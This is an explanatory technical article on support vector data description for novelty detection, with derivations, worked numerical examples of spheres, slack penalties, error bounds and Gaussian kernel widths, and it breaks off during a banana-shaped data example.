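# Support vector data description for novelty detection, and its limits in high dimensions and uneven density

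## Recognising unfamiliar inputs from normal examples alone

Support vector data description (SVDD) is a machine-learning method that fits a closed boundary around a set of examples and flags any new input that falls outside it. David Tax and Robert Duin, of Delft University of Technology, first presented it in a conference paper, *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (1999), where they mostly called it support vector domain description. They published a full account, *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), in the journal *Machine Learning*. The method is still in use. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (Hussein and Anwar, 2025) describes recent variants that find faults in rotating machinery and fuel cells.

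Detecting machine faults was an early motivation for the inventors of support vector data description. An engineer wants an alarm that goes off when a machine develops a problem. Recording the machine while it runs well costs almost nothing, but Tax (2001) pointed out in his doctoral thesis, *One-class classification*, that collecting a full set of faults would mean wrecking the machine in every possible way. An ordinary classifier uses examples of each class to learn to tell them apart, and here there are hardly any examples of faults.

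Tax also wanted a separate detector to catch unfamiliar objects before they reach a classifier, because a classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes. Suppose a classifier sorts apples from pears by weight and computes the probability of "pear" as 1/(1 + e^(−(w − 175)/10)), with w in grams. At 200 grams the probability is 0.92, which is reasonable for a fairly heavy fruit. At 1,000 grams, the weight of a small melon, it is indistinguishable from 1, although nothing in the training data looked like a melon. Tax noted that neural networks also tend to give high-confidence outputs for objects remote from the training set. The problem persisted after the 1990s. *Novel Class Discovery* (2023), a survey, traces two later research fields, open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, to this same unfounded confidence.

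### One class, seen from one side

One-class classification means learning to recognise one class from examples of that class alone. These examples are the normal data, which Tax and Duin call target data. "Normal" here means ordinary or acceptable and does not refer to the normal distribution. Each example is a list of measurements, or features, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The rest of this report relies on what Tax calls the continuity assumption, which is that two points close together in this space represent similar things in real life. If the features do not have that property, no boundary through the space will be much use for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

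A one-class detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score measures either how far a new input lies from the normal data or how closely it resembles them. The detector rejects the input if its distance is above the threshold or its resemblance is below it.

The task is harder than ordinary classification because the examples lie only inside the boundary, rather than on both sides of it. This makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction, or even which features to measure. Tax therefore expected one-class methods to need more data than ordinary classifiers, and he did not recommend them where good samples of both classes exist. An ordinary classifier works better in that case because its boundary does not have to completely enclose one class.

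In practice, training data are less clean than the definition suggests. Most examples are normal, but a usable method has to tolerate a few anomalies. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that a machine may already have begun to wear, unnoticed, while engineers were collecting its "healthy" recordings.

### Novelty, outlier, anomaly, out-of-distribution

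Researchers have several words for an input that does not belong, but they do not agree on how the words differ. Ruff and colleagues illustrate one common set of distinctions with cats. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different source. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a cat. A newly created breed is a novelty because the class itself has changed and the model should change with it. Once the detector has found these inputs, analysts often want to study the anomalies, delete the outliers as measurement errors, and retrain the model on the novelties.

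"Out-of-distribution" is the newest of the terms. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date it to 2017. It usually applies when there are several labelled classes, say ten kinds of animal, and the task is to detect an input that belongs to none of them, as *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines it. According to another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), anomaly detectors typically train on normal samples alone, while out-of-distribution detectors have labelled categories. According to *Novel Class Discovery*, out-of-distribution detectors generally get some out-of-distribution samples during training as well. Basic SVDD has neither the labels nor these samples, which matters when the two are compared on a benchmark.

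Some taxonomies, such as the one in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), set outlier detection apart because the method has access to all the observations at once, with no separate stage in which new inputs arrive. Cleaning a finished database fits this description, but monitoring a running machine does not, because new readings keep arriving.

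The choice of term matters little for the choice of method. Ruff and colleagues drop their own distinction between anomaly, outlier and novelty because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same, and Hussein and Anwar use the words interchangeably. This section uses "unfamiliar input" for all three, meaning an input unlike the training data. Whether rejecting such an input is a mistake, though, depends on what the user wants to accept. If the user wants to accept cats, a detector that rejects a LaPerm, which is a cat, has made a mistake, however few LaPerms were in the training set.

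### Counting the mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two ways. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it rejects, and the miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. (Tax and Duin call these errors of the first and second kind.)

Suppose an engineer tests a detector on 20 recordings of a healthy motor and 5 of faulty ones. The detector gives more unusual recordings higher scores. The healthy recordings score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and the faulty ones score 10.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. The engineer chooses a threshold and accepts every recording that scores at or below it.

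| Accept scores up to | Healthy recordings rejected | False alarm rate | Faulty recordings accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 17 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 19 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Adjusting the threshold to reduce false alarms causes more unfamiliar inputs to be missed, and no setting eliminates both errors. The right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disease, while an operator monitoring a huge stream of data may switch off an alarm that sounds too often.

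Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. In the motor example, pairing each of the 5 faulty recordings with each of the 20 healthy ones gives 100 pairs. The faulty recording at 10.5 scores higher than 10 healthy ones, the one at 18.5 higher than 18, the one at 19.5 higher than 19, and the last two higher than all 20. The faulty recording therefore scores higher in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5.

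An average over all thresholds includes thresholds that nobody would choose. Tax therefore measured only the part of the curve where the detector rejects between 5% and 50% of the normal data, reasoning that a description that rejects more than half of its own class is of little use. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold. Some papers set the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs (19 of the 20, so a threshold of 19) and report the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted, here 40%. Others set it to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and report the share of normal inputs wrongly rejected. With only five faulty recordings, catching 95% means catching all five, which takes a threshold just below 10.5 and rejects 10 of the 20 healthy recordings, or 50%. The same detector can therefore have an FPR95 of 40% or 50% on the same data, depending on which class the paper calls positive.

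All these figures except the false alarm rate require unfamiliar examples, which a one-class problem may not have. Tax and Duin stated in 1999 that normal data alone can be used to estimate how many normal inputs the detector will reject, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will accept. If detectors were judged only by their false alarm rate, the best would be one that accepts everything, because its rate would be zero.

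Escaping from this absurdity takes an assumption about inputs that nobody has seen. The usual one is that they scatter evenly over the whole space. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is normal is

P(normal | x) = p(x | normal) P(normal) / [p(x | normal) P(normal) + p(x | unfamiliar) P(unfamiliar)].

If p(x | unfamiliar) is the same everywhere, the whole expression varies only with p(x | normal), the density of normal data at x, and increases with it. Under the same assumption, the number of unfamiliar inputs that fall inside a region is proportional to its volume. So among all regions that hold, say, 95% of the normal data, the smallest has the lowest miss rate. This is the reason for wanting a tight boundary, but it depends on the assumption, and real faults need not scatter evenly. A slightly worn bearing, for example, may produce vibrations just outside the usual range, in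 one particular direction. Tax conceded that a different boundary would then do better, and that without example outliers there is no way to check.

### The whole density, or only its edge

An obvious way to use the formula is to estimate the density of the normal data everywhere and reject inputs where it is low. The density model can be a single Gaussian, or bell shape, which assumes that the data form one rounded cloud. Another option is a Parzen estimator, which places a small bump on every training point and adds up the bumps, with only their width to choose. Tax expected density methods to work well given a large and typical sample. They also have the advantage that, if the density model is right, cutting it off at a threshold gives the region of smallest volume.

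Estimating the full density generally takes more data than other ways of finding the boundary a detector needs. Ruff and colleagues explain this in terms of level sets. A level set is the region where the density exceeds some value, like the land above a given contour line on a map. A detector needs only one level set, but estimating the full density amounts to finding all of them.

Boundary methods try to draw the line between normal and novel inputs directly, without first estimating a density. They follow a principle that Vapnik (1999) set out in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* for anyone working with limited data: "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Vapnik, one of the founders of the support vector machine, the classifier on which Tax and Duin modelled their method, had a technical reason for singling out density estimation. A density is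 the slope of the cumulative distribution function, which for a single feature gives the share of the data lying below each value. A finite sample gives only a step function that approximates this curve. The approximation improves as data accumulate, but its slope is zero on every step and infinite at every jump, so recovering the density is an ill-posed problem that requires some added assumption about smoothness.

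Vapnik gave the example of separating two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution. The standard method estimates a mean and a covariance matrix for each class and derives the dividing surface from them. With 256 features, as in one of his experiments, each covariance matrix has 32,896 distinct entries, and the method inverts each matrix, which magnifies errors in them. Vapnik reported that this method seldom works in practice in high dimensions. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested using a simpler linear rule even where its assumptions are false.

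Vapnik was writing about problems with labelled examples of both classes. Tax extended the principle to a single class, which is plausible but rests on analogy. The principle is advice about where to use scarce data, and does not guarantee that a given direct method will find a better boundary than a decent density estimate would. SVDD is one such direct method, which looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal data, usually after a transformation that lets the boundary take shapes other than a sphere.

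One advantage Tax claims for boundary methods is that they need fewer examples than density methods. This depends on how the features are scaled, because boundary methods use distances between points. If one feature runs from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, the first almost entirely determines the distance between two inputs. Some of the effort saved on collecting data therefore goes into choosing and scaling features. Ruff and colleagues warn that noisy or irrelevant features can dominate the distances and hide the anomalies. Tax also found that SVDD itself breaks down with very small samples, because some training points must always lie on the boundary, and in a tiny sample those points are a large share of the data.

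The other promise is that the boundary does not depend on how often each kind of normal input was sampled. For example, a training set might contain 980 recordings of a motor idling and 20 of it at full load, because idling was easier to record. If the full-load recordings lie in a separate region where the estimated density is lowest, a density method that cuts off the lowest 5% of the training data rejects all 20 of them and 30 of the idling recordings. If the motor then spends half its time at full load in a factory, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 52%. Tax argued that a boundary method should avoid this problem, because the user only has to supply examples that mark the limits of normal running, in whatever proportions are convenient. His measurements on a water pump gave the idea some early support. Hussein and Anwar, writing in December 2025, still describe boundary methods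 as usually insensitive to the sampling and density of the normal class.

A boundary around the full extent of the data would include the 20 full-load recordings, but a density contour would exclude them, because thinly sampled regions are the first to fall below its threshold. Ruff and colleagues describe one-class methods, including SVDD, as ways of estimating such a contour. When the sampling is this uneven, the same boundary cannot fit both descriptions. The following sections test both, beginning with the sphere and what determines which points it leaves out.

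## Finding the smallest sphere around the data

In its strictest form, SVDD fits the smallest sphere that contains every training point. On a line this sphere is an interval, and in a plane it is a circle. One bad recording far from the rest spoils the fit because the sphere must grow to include it. Tax and Duin therefore allowed training points to fall outside the sphere, with a penalty that increases with their distance from it.

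### From a sphere to a set of weights

Let x₁, ..., x_N be the training points, a the centre of the sphere and R its radius. Each point also has a slack ξᵢ, which is zero if the point lies inside the sphere. SVDD finds the centre, radius and slacks that minimise

R² + C(ξ₁ + ... + ξ_N),

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every point.

Here ‖xᵢ − a‖ is the distance from a point to the centre, and C is the amount each unit of slack adds to the objective. The slack is a difference between squared distances. A point 5 units from the centre of a sphere with radius 3 has a slack of 25 − 9 = 16, although it lies only 2 units beyond the surface. Both parts of the objective are in squared units, so switching every feature from metres to millimetres does not require a new value of C.

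The usual way to minimise something under constraints is to form the Lagrangian. It adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by a number that cannot be negative. With αᵢ for the distance constraints and γᵢ for the constraints ξᵢ ≥ 0, it is

L = R² + C Σξᵢ − Σαᵢ(R² + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) − Σγᵢξᵢ.

At the solution, the derivatives of L are zero, which gives three conditions:

- The derivative with respect to R² gives Σαᵢ = 1.
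- The derivative with respect to a gives a = Σαᵢxᵢ.
- The derivative with respect to ξᵢ gives αᵢ + γᵢ = C. Since γᵢ cannot be negative, αᵢ cannot exceed C.

The centre is therefore a weighted average of the training points, with weights αᵢ. Substituting these conditions into L removes the radius and the slacks, and leaves a problem in the weights alone. Mathematicians call the original problem the primal and this one the dual. The dual is to maximise

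Σαᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ) − ΣΣαᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σαᵢ = 1,

where xᵢ·xⱼ is the inner product of two points, the sum of the products of their features.

This quantity is the variance of the training points when point i has probability αᵢ. SVDD thus chooses the weights αᵢ, which sum to 1 and are each at most C, to make this variance as large as possible. The weight goes to the outermost points, and those deep inside get none.

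One more rule connects the weights to the positions. At the solution, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. This leaves three cases:

| Weight | What follows | Position of the point |
|---|---|---|
| αᵢ = 0 | γᵢ = C, so the slack is zero | Inside the sphere |
| 0 < αᵢ < C | The slack is zero and the distance equals R | On the boundary |
| αᵢ = C | The squared distance equals R² + ξᵢ | Outside the sphere |

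(In exceptional cases, a point with weight 0 or C can also lie exactly on the boundary.) The points with non-zero weight are the support vectors. They alone determine the centre, and any support vector with a weight strictly between 0 and C gives the radius. The detector rejects a new point z if

‖z − a‖² = z·z − 2Σαᵢ(z·xᵢ) + ΣΣαᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

is greater than R². Both the dual and this test use the data only through inner products, and the next section replaces these with a kernel.

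### Four points on a line

Suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2 and 10. With no slack allowed, putting weight 0.5 on each end point gives the largest variance. The centre and radius are both 5, so the detector accepts everything from 0 to 10, including the empty stretch between 2 and 10.

When C is 0.4, the end points can have a weight of at most 0.4 each, which leaves 0.2 to divide between the points 1 and 2. Putting it all on 1 gives a variance of 22.56, and putting it all on 2 gives 21.44. The best weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so the centre is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2. The point 1 has a weight between 0 and C, so it lies on the boundary and the radius is 4.2 − 1 = 3.2. The detector accepts everything from 1 to 7.4.

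R² is 10.24. The point 0 has a slack of 17.64 − 10.24 = 7.4, and the point 10 has a slack of 33.64 − 10.24 = 23.4. The primal objective is therefore 10.24 + 0.4 × 30.8 = 22.56, which equals the dual objective. No sphere can have a primal objective below the dual objective for any permitted weights, so this sphere is optimal.

| C | Weights on 0, 1, 2, 10 | Centre | Radius | Accepted interval | Training points rejected |
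|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 10 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1 to 7.4 | 0 and 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 5 | 0, 1 and 10 |

No value of C keeps 0, 1 and 2 inside the sphere and leaves out 10, the point most people would call the odd one out. Slack lets 10 fall outside, but 10 still has a weight of C in the average that forms the centre. This pulls the centre towards 10, and 0 then falls outside too. C cannot usefully go below 0.25 with four points, so a single stray point always has a large influence. With 1,000 points, C can be as low as 0.001, and one stray point can have a correspondingly small influence.

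### Choosing C through ν

C is hard to interpret on its own. It is easier to choose ν (nu), the parameter Schölkopf and colleagues used for the one-class support vector machine in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), and then set C = 1/(νN).

Every point outside the sphere has weight C, and all the weights add up to 1, so at most 1/C = νN points can lie outside. No point has a weight above C, so at least νN points must have nonzero weight. Therefore ν is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the sphere and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors. In the example with C = 0.4, νN is 2.5, two points lie outside, and three are support vectors. For 1,000 recordings and ν = 0.05, C is 0.02, and the sphere leaves out at most 50.

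Setting ν limits how many normal points fall outside the sphere, but not which ones. A later section shows why these points tend to come from sparse regions.

### Estimating the false alarm rate

The share of training points outside the sphere is a poor estimate of the share of new normal inputs the detector will reject. The strict sphere is fitted to contain every training point, so it rejects none of them, but new points from the same source will sometimes fall just outside it.

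Tax and Duin got a better estimate from a leave-one-out argument. Each training point is removed in turn, a new sphere is fitted to the rest with the same C, and the removed point is checked against it. If that point had zero weight, the remaining weights still satisfy all the conditions, so the new sphere is the same as the old one, which contains the point. Only support vectors can fail the check, so the share of failures is at most the number of support vectors divided by N.

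Averaged over random samples of N points, this share of failures equals the expected false alarm rate of a sphere fitted to N − 1 points. The expected share of support vectors is therefore an upper limit on that rate. For the strict sphere around 0, 1, 2 and 10, the limit is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The leave-one-out check also gives 50%, because the interval starts at 1 without 0 and ends at 2 without 10, so each end point fails when it is left out.

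On a line, the strict sphere is the interval from the lowest training point to the highest. If N + 1 points are drawn independently from a continuous distribution and the first N are used for training, the last point is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1. It falls outside the interval only if it is the lowest or the highest, so it is rejected with probability 2/(N + 1). This matches the leave-one-out limit for a sample of N + 1.

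Tax and Duin admitted that SVDD breaks down when the user demands a very low false alarm rate. The formula above helps explain why. For data on a line, a rate of 0.1% requires about 2,000 training points, even though only two of them determine the interval. With more features, more points usually determine the sphere, up to 21 for 20 features. With 21 such points, the leave-one-out limit falls to 0.1% only at about 21,000 training points. The boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a small sample contains few of them.

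The leave-one-out limit also concerns an average over many possible training sets, while an engineer has only one. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (Campi and Garatti, 2021) proves lower and upper limits on the false alarm rate of an individual detector. These limits are calculated from N, a chosen confidence level and the number of training points that lie on or outside the sphere. The result holds for any sample size and requires no knowledge of the data's distribution.

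Campi and Garatti computed these limits for a confidence of 99.999%. With 1,000 training points, of which 20 lie on the boundary and 100 outside, the false alarm rate is between 7.4% and 18%. For the same case, an older bound by Graepel and colleagues (2005) gives only an upper limit, 35.1%. With 2,000 points in the same proportions, 40 on the boundary and 200 outside, the range narrows to between 8.5% and 16%. As N grows, both limits approach the share of training points on or outside the boundary, here 12%. For a strict sphere with 10 of 1,000 points on its boundary, the range is from 0 to 3.6%, so even these limits are too loose to guarantee a rate of 0.1%.

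In an earlier paper, *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, Campi and Garatti (2020) tested the theory on support vector regression, a related method that predicts a number and gives a margin of error. They drew 200 fresh training sets of 2,000 points and tested each fitted model on 10,000 further points. All 200 measured error rates fell within the predicted limits. The limits also help in choosing C, because the user can fit the sphere at several values of C and compare its size with the range of its false alarm rate. To cover ten values at once, the user can allow each a tenth of the risk that its range is wrong, which widens the ranges only slightly.

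The theorem assumes that points have zero probability of landing exactly on the surface of any given sphere. This can fail if the data contain many identical readings. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the training points are independent draws from the same distribution as the future inputs. The motor in the previous section doesn't meet this condition. It runs at full load far more often in the factory than in its training recordings, so limits that would be correct for a motor that mostly idles could be badly wrong for this one. *Risk Analysis and Design* (2025) begins to extend the theory to cases where the training and deployment data come from different distributions, such as when engineers design a device using a simulator.

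### Corrections to the original mathematics

The derivation above treats R² as a single variable, which corrects a flaw in the original derivation. Tax and Duin differentiated with respect to R, obtained R(1 − Σαᵢ) = 0, and concluded that the weights add up to 1, but this does not follow if R is zero. *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, by Chang, Lee and Lin, works through the consequences of this and other gaps.

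The SVDD problem is not convex as Tax and Duin wrote it, because R² appears in the constraints with the wrong sign. In a convex problem, any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is also the best overall. Replacing R² with a new variable that cannot be negative makes the problem convex, an idea that Chang and colleagues took from earlier work. They also proved that the primal and the dual always have the same optimal value, which earlier authors had assumed without checking. *Towards Convexity in Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) still lists nonconvexity as an unsolved issue in SVDD, but the change of variable solves it for the basic method.

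The penalty C is useful only between 1/N and 1. If C is below 1/N, the dual has no solution, because N weights of at most C cannot add up to 1. The primal still has a solution, with a radius of zero and the mean of the data as the centre. In the four-point example, C = 0.2 gives a sphere consisting of the single point 3.25, and the detector rejects every training point. Users of the SVDD tool for LIBSVM, a widely used software library, ran into this problem. Every value of C above 1 gives the strict sphere, because no weight can exceed the total of 1. In the four-point example, the strict sphere already appears when C exceeds 0.5.

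The centre is always unique, but the radius may not be. If every weight is either 0 or C, Tax and Duin's recipe for the radius can't be used, because it needs a point with a weight strictly in between. At C = 0.5, the four points have weights 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the centre is 5. Any R² between 16 and 25 then gives the same objective value, because R² + 0.5 × 2 × (25 − R²) is always 25.

The choice of radius changes what the detector accepts. Campi and Garatti take the smallest radius, which is 4 here, so the detector accepts 1 to 9. Chang and colleagues follow LIBSVM and take the midpoint of the range for R², which gives about 0.47 to 9.53. The largest radius gives 0 to 10 and rejects none of the training points. All three are correct solutions. The ambiguity can arise only when 1/C is a whole number, but round parameter values often meet this condition. For example, with 1,000 points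 and ν = 0.05, 1/C is 50.

Chang and colleagues also analysed a version that penalises the square of each slack. Its radius is always unique, but the value of C at which the radius shrinks to zero depends on the data, so the rule of keeping C above 1/N no longer applies.

### The same boundary from a plane

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) uses a plane where SVDD uses a sphere. The plane separates the training points from the origin and lies as far from the origin as the slack allows. The method minimises ½‖w‖² − b + C Σζᵢ, subject to w·xᵢ ≥ b − ζᵢ and ζᵢ ≥ 0, where w sets the plane's direction, b sets its offset, and ζᵢ is the slack for point xᵢ. It accepts a new point z if w·z ≥ b.

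The two methods give the same answer when every point has length 1. Expanding the SVDD constraint gives

1 − 2a·xᵢ + ‖a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ.

Define b = (1 + ‖a‖² − R²)/2. The constraint then becomes a·xᵢ ≥ b − ξᵢ/2, which is the constraint of the one-class SVM with w = a and ζᵢ = ξᵢ/2. Replacing R² in the SVDD objective by 1 + ‖a‖² − 2b gives

1 + 2[½‖a‖² − b + C Σζᵢ].

The bracket is the one-class SVM objective. Adding 1 and doubling do not change which solution is best, so the centre of the sphere is also the direction of the plane. (This requires C to be above 1/N, so that the condition R² ≥ 0 has no effect.)

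For example, if the data are two points on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, at angles of 60° and −60°, the smallest sphere around them has its centre at (0.5, 0) and R² = 0.75. The squared distance from that centre to a point on the circle at angle θ is 1.25 − cos θ, so SVDD accepts the point if cos θ is at least 0.5. The one-class SVM has w = (0.5, 0) and b = 0.25, and accepts the point if 0.5 cos θ is at least 0.25, which is the same condition.

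The two methods can disagree badly when points have unequal lengths. Fitted without slack to the points 1, 2 and 10 on a line, a one-class SVM accepts everything from 1 upwards, while SVDD accepts only values from 1 to 10. Their equivalence for points of equal length matters in practice because the Gaussian kernel, the usual choice for both methods, gives every point a length of 1.

### Training with known outliers

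When an engineer has a few recordings of faults, SVDD can use them by reversing the constraint, so that a known outlier o should satisfy ‖o − a‖² ≥ R² − ξ, with a separate penalty on its slack ξ. The formula for the centre subtracts the weighted outliers, which moves the centre away from them. The sum of the normal weights minus the sum of the outlier weights must equal 1.

In the four-point example with C = 0.4, the detector accepts everything from 1 to 7.4. If the engineer learns that 6 is a fault and sets the penalty for outlier slack to 0.4 as well, the weights on 0, 1, 2 and 10 become 0.4, 0.34, 0 and 0.4, and the outlier has a weight of −0.14. The centre moves to 3.5 and the radius shrinks to 2.5. The detector now accepts only 1 to 6, with the known fault exactly on the boundary, and still accepts the same two normal points.

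The smaller sphere also rejects new faults between 6 and 7.4. It would still accept a different kind of fault, such as one at 4, so known outliers help mainly when future ones resemble them.

Known outliers can also make the detector worse if they overlap the normal data. Suppose the recording labelled as a fault is at 1.5, between the normal points 1 and 2. With the same penalties, the centre becomes 4.1 and the radius 2.6, so the detector accepts 1.5 to 6.7 and rejects three of the four normal points, one more than before. Reducing the penalty on outlier slack from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the detector accept 1 to 7.3, which again includes the normal point 1, along with the supposed fault. A lower penalty therefore makes sense when the engineer doubts the fault labels or expects the two groups to overlap.

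### Computing cost

The dual has one weight per training point and uses the inner product of every pair of points. For 100,000 points, the table of inner products has 10 billion entries, which take up 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. The running time of a general-purpose solver grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so doubling the data makes the solver take about eight times as long. Chang and colleagues note that the dual is almost the same as that of an ordinary support vector machine, so the specialised solvers for those machines also work here. These solvers update a few weights at a time, without needing to hold the whole table in memory.

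According to *A note on kernelizing the smallest enclosing ball for machine learning*, a small subset of the data is enough to approximate the strict sphere with less computation. The smallest sphere around a well-chosen subset of about 1/ε points contains all the data once its radius is multiplied by 1 + ε. For a tolerance of 1%, the subset has about 100 points, regardless of the number of training points or features.

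Checking a new input takes much less computation than training. Without a kernel, the detector stores only the centre and the radius, and computes one distance per input. With a kernel, it compares the input with every support vector, so the computation grows with their number. At least νN of the N training points are support vectors, so with 100,000 training points and ν = 0.05, each input requires at least 5,000 comparisons.

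## How kernel width changes the boundary

A sphere is a poor outline for most data, as the example of the points 0, 1, 2 and 10 showed. SVDD can draw more flexible outlines by fitting its sphere in another space, where the data have a different shape. A kernel function makes this practical. With the usual kernel, the width s controls how closely the outline follows the data.

### Replacing the inner product

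Suppose a function φ turns each point x into a longer list of features, φ(x), and SVDD fits its sphere to these mapped points. A kernel is a function K(x, y) that equals the inner product φ(x)·φ(y). Since SVDD uses the data only through inner products, it can use the kernel without ever computing φ(x).

With one feature, for example, K(x, y) = (1 + xy)² expands to 1 + 2xy + x²y², which is the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2y, y²). The kernel therefore maps each number to a point on a parabola. A sphere can cut this parabola in four places, and the part of the parabola inside the sphere then corresponds to two separate intervals on the original line. With other kernels and more features, the boundary can bend, enclose holes or break into several pieces.

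Ordinary support vector machines often use the polynomial kernel, K(x, y) = (x·y)^d. It works badly in SVDD because an inner product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them, and the power d exaggerates differences in length. With d = 6, a vector that is 10% longer than another becomes 77% longer after the mapping. The longest training vectors end up far from all the others and largely determine the sphere.

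With two training points at (5, 0) and (10, 0), the plain sphere accepts nothing more than 2.5 units from the horizontal axis. With a polynomial kernel of degree 6, the detector accepts the point (6.6, 4.5), so its boundary is looser than the sphere it was supposed to improve. It also accepts (−6.6, −4.5), on the far side of the origin, because an even power removes the minus sign. On class 1 of Imox, a real data set of handwritten letters, Tax and Duin found an error of 74.5% with a polynomial kernel and 17.6% with a Gaussian one.

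### The Gaussian kernel at four widths

The Gaussian kernel is

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²).

It depends only on the distance between two points, so long vectors get no special influence. Its value is 1 for identical points, 0.37 for points a distance s apart and 0.02 at twice that distance. (Some papers write 2s² in place of s². Multiplying their widths by √2 gives the values used here.)

Because K(z, z) is always 1, the squared distance from a new point to the centre becomes

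1 − 2f(z) + ΣΣαᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where f(z) = ΣαᵢK(z, xᵢ).

Only the kernel score f(z) depends on the input z, so the detector accepts z if f(z) is at least as high as the score of a support vector on the boundary.

For the four points on a line, with C = 0.4, the solutions are:

| Width s | Weights on 0, 1, 2, 10 | Accepted | Training points rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250, 0.245, 0.250, 0.255 | The four points and almost nothing else | None |
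| 2 | 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 to 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 1 to 6.1 | 0 and 10 |
| 100 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 1 to 7.4 | 0 and 10 |

At s = 2 the detector keeps 0, 1 and 2 and rejects only 10, which the plain sphere could not do at any C. The point at 10 still has a weight of 0.4, but its similarity to the other three is practically zero, so it adds almost nothing to their scores. At s = 0.5 the detector rejects even 0.5 and 1.5, which lie between normal points. At s = 100 it accepts the same interval as the plain sphere.

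### From a density estimate to a plain sphere

With a Gaussian kernel, the dual is to maximise

1 − Σαᵢ² − Σαᵢαⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the last sum runs over pairs of different points. As s shrinks, K goes to zero for every such pair, and only Σαᵢ² is left to minimise. Weights that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so every point becomes a support vector with weight 1/N. The score is then

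f(z) = (1/N) ΣK(z, xᵢ),

which is a Parzen density estimate apart from a constant factor. Setting C to its minimum of 1/N has the same effect on the score at any width, since no weight can then differ from 1/N.

A Parzen estimate can be a useful detector. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) replaces the single model with many models, each trained on one data point, and reports results similar to the one-class SVM's on 27 data sets. With a Gaussian kernel, each one-point model is a single bump, so averaging the scores of all the models gives a Parzen estimate. The problem at small s is the strict boundary, which passes through every training point and leaves almost no room for new ones.

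At the other extreme, when s is much larger than any distance in the data, a Taylor expansion gives K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≈ 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s². Substituting this into the dual and using Σαᵢ = 1 gives

(1/s²) ΣΣαᵢαⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = (2/s²)[Σαᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ) − ΣΣαᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)].

The bracketed expression is the dual objective for the plain sphere. The factor 2/s² does not affect which weights are best, so SVDD reduces to the plain sphere.

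### When every pair is equally similar

One case can be solved exactly at every width. Suppose all pairs of training points have the same kernel value k. The dual becomes (1 − k)(1 − Σαᵢ²), so the best weights are again 1/N each. Every training point then has the score k + (1 − k)/N, and the squared radius is

R² = (1 − 1/N)(1 − k).

A new normal point that is just as similar to the others has the score k. Its squared distance from the centre is (1 + 1/N)(1 − k), slightly more than R². An input very far from all the data has a score of 0. For N = 50:

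| Kernel value k | R² | Squared distance of a new normal point | Squared distance of a very remote input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.102 | 1.902 |

The strict sphere rejects the new normal point at every width, as the leave-one-out estimate would suggest when all 50 training points are support vectors. But the width still affects whether a looser threshold can separate the normal point from the remote one. At k = 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.098 to 0.11 accepts the normal point and still rejects the remote one, while at k = 0 no threshold can separate them. Data with many features can come close to this symmetric case, as a later section explains.

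### Fitting a banana

Researchers often test kernel widths on points scattered in the shape of a banana, because a sphere around them also covers the empty space inside the curve. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, Tax and Duin (2001) drew the boundary around such a set at widths of 2, 5 and 12. The boundary followed small details in the data at a width of 2 and was practically a circle at 12, which is about the size of the whole data set.

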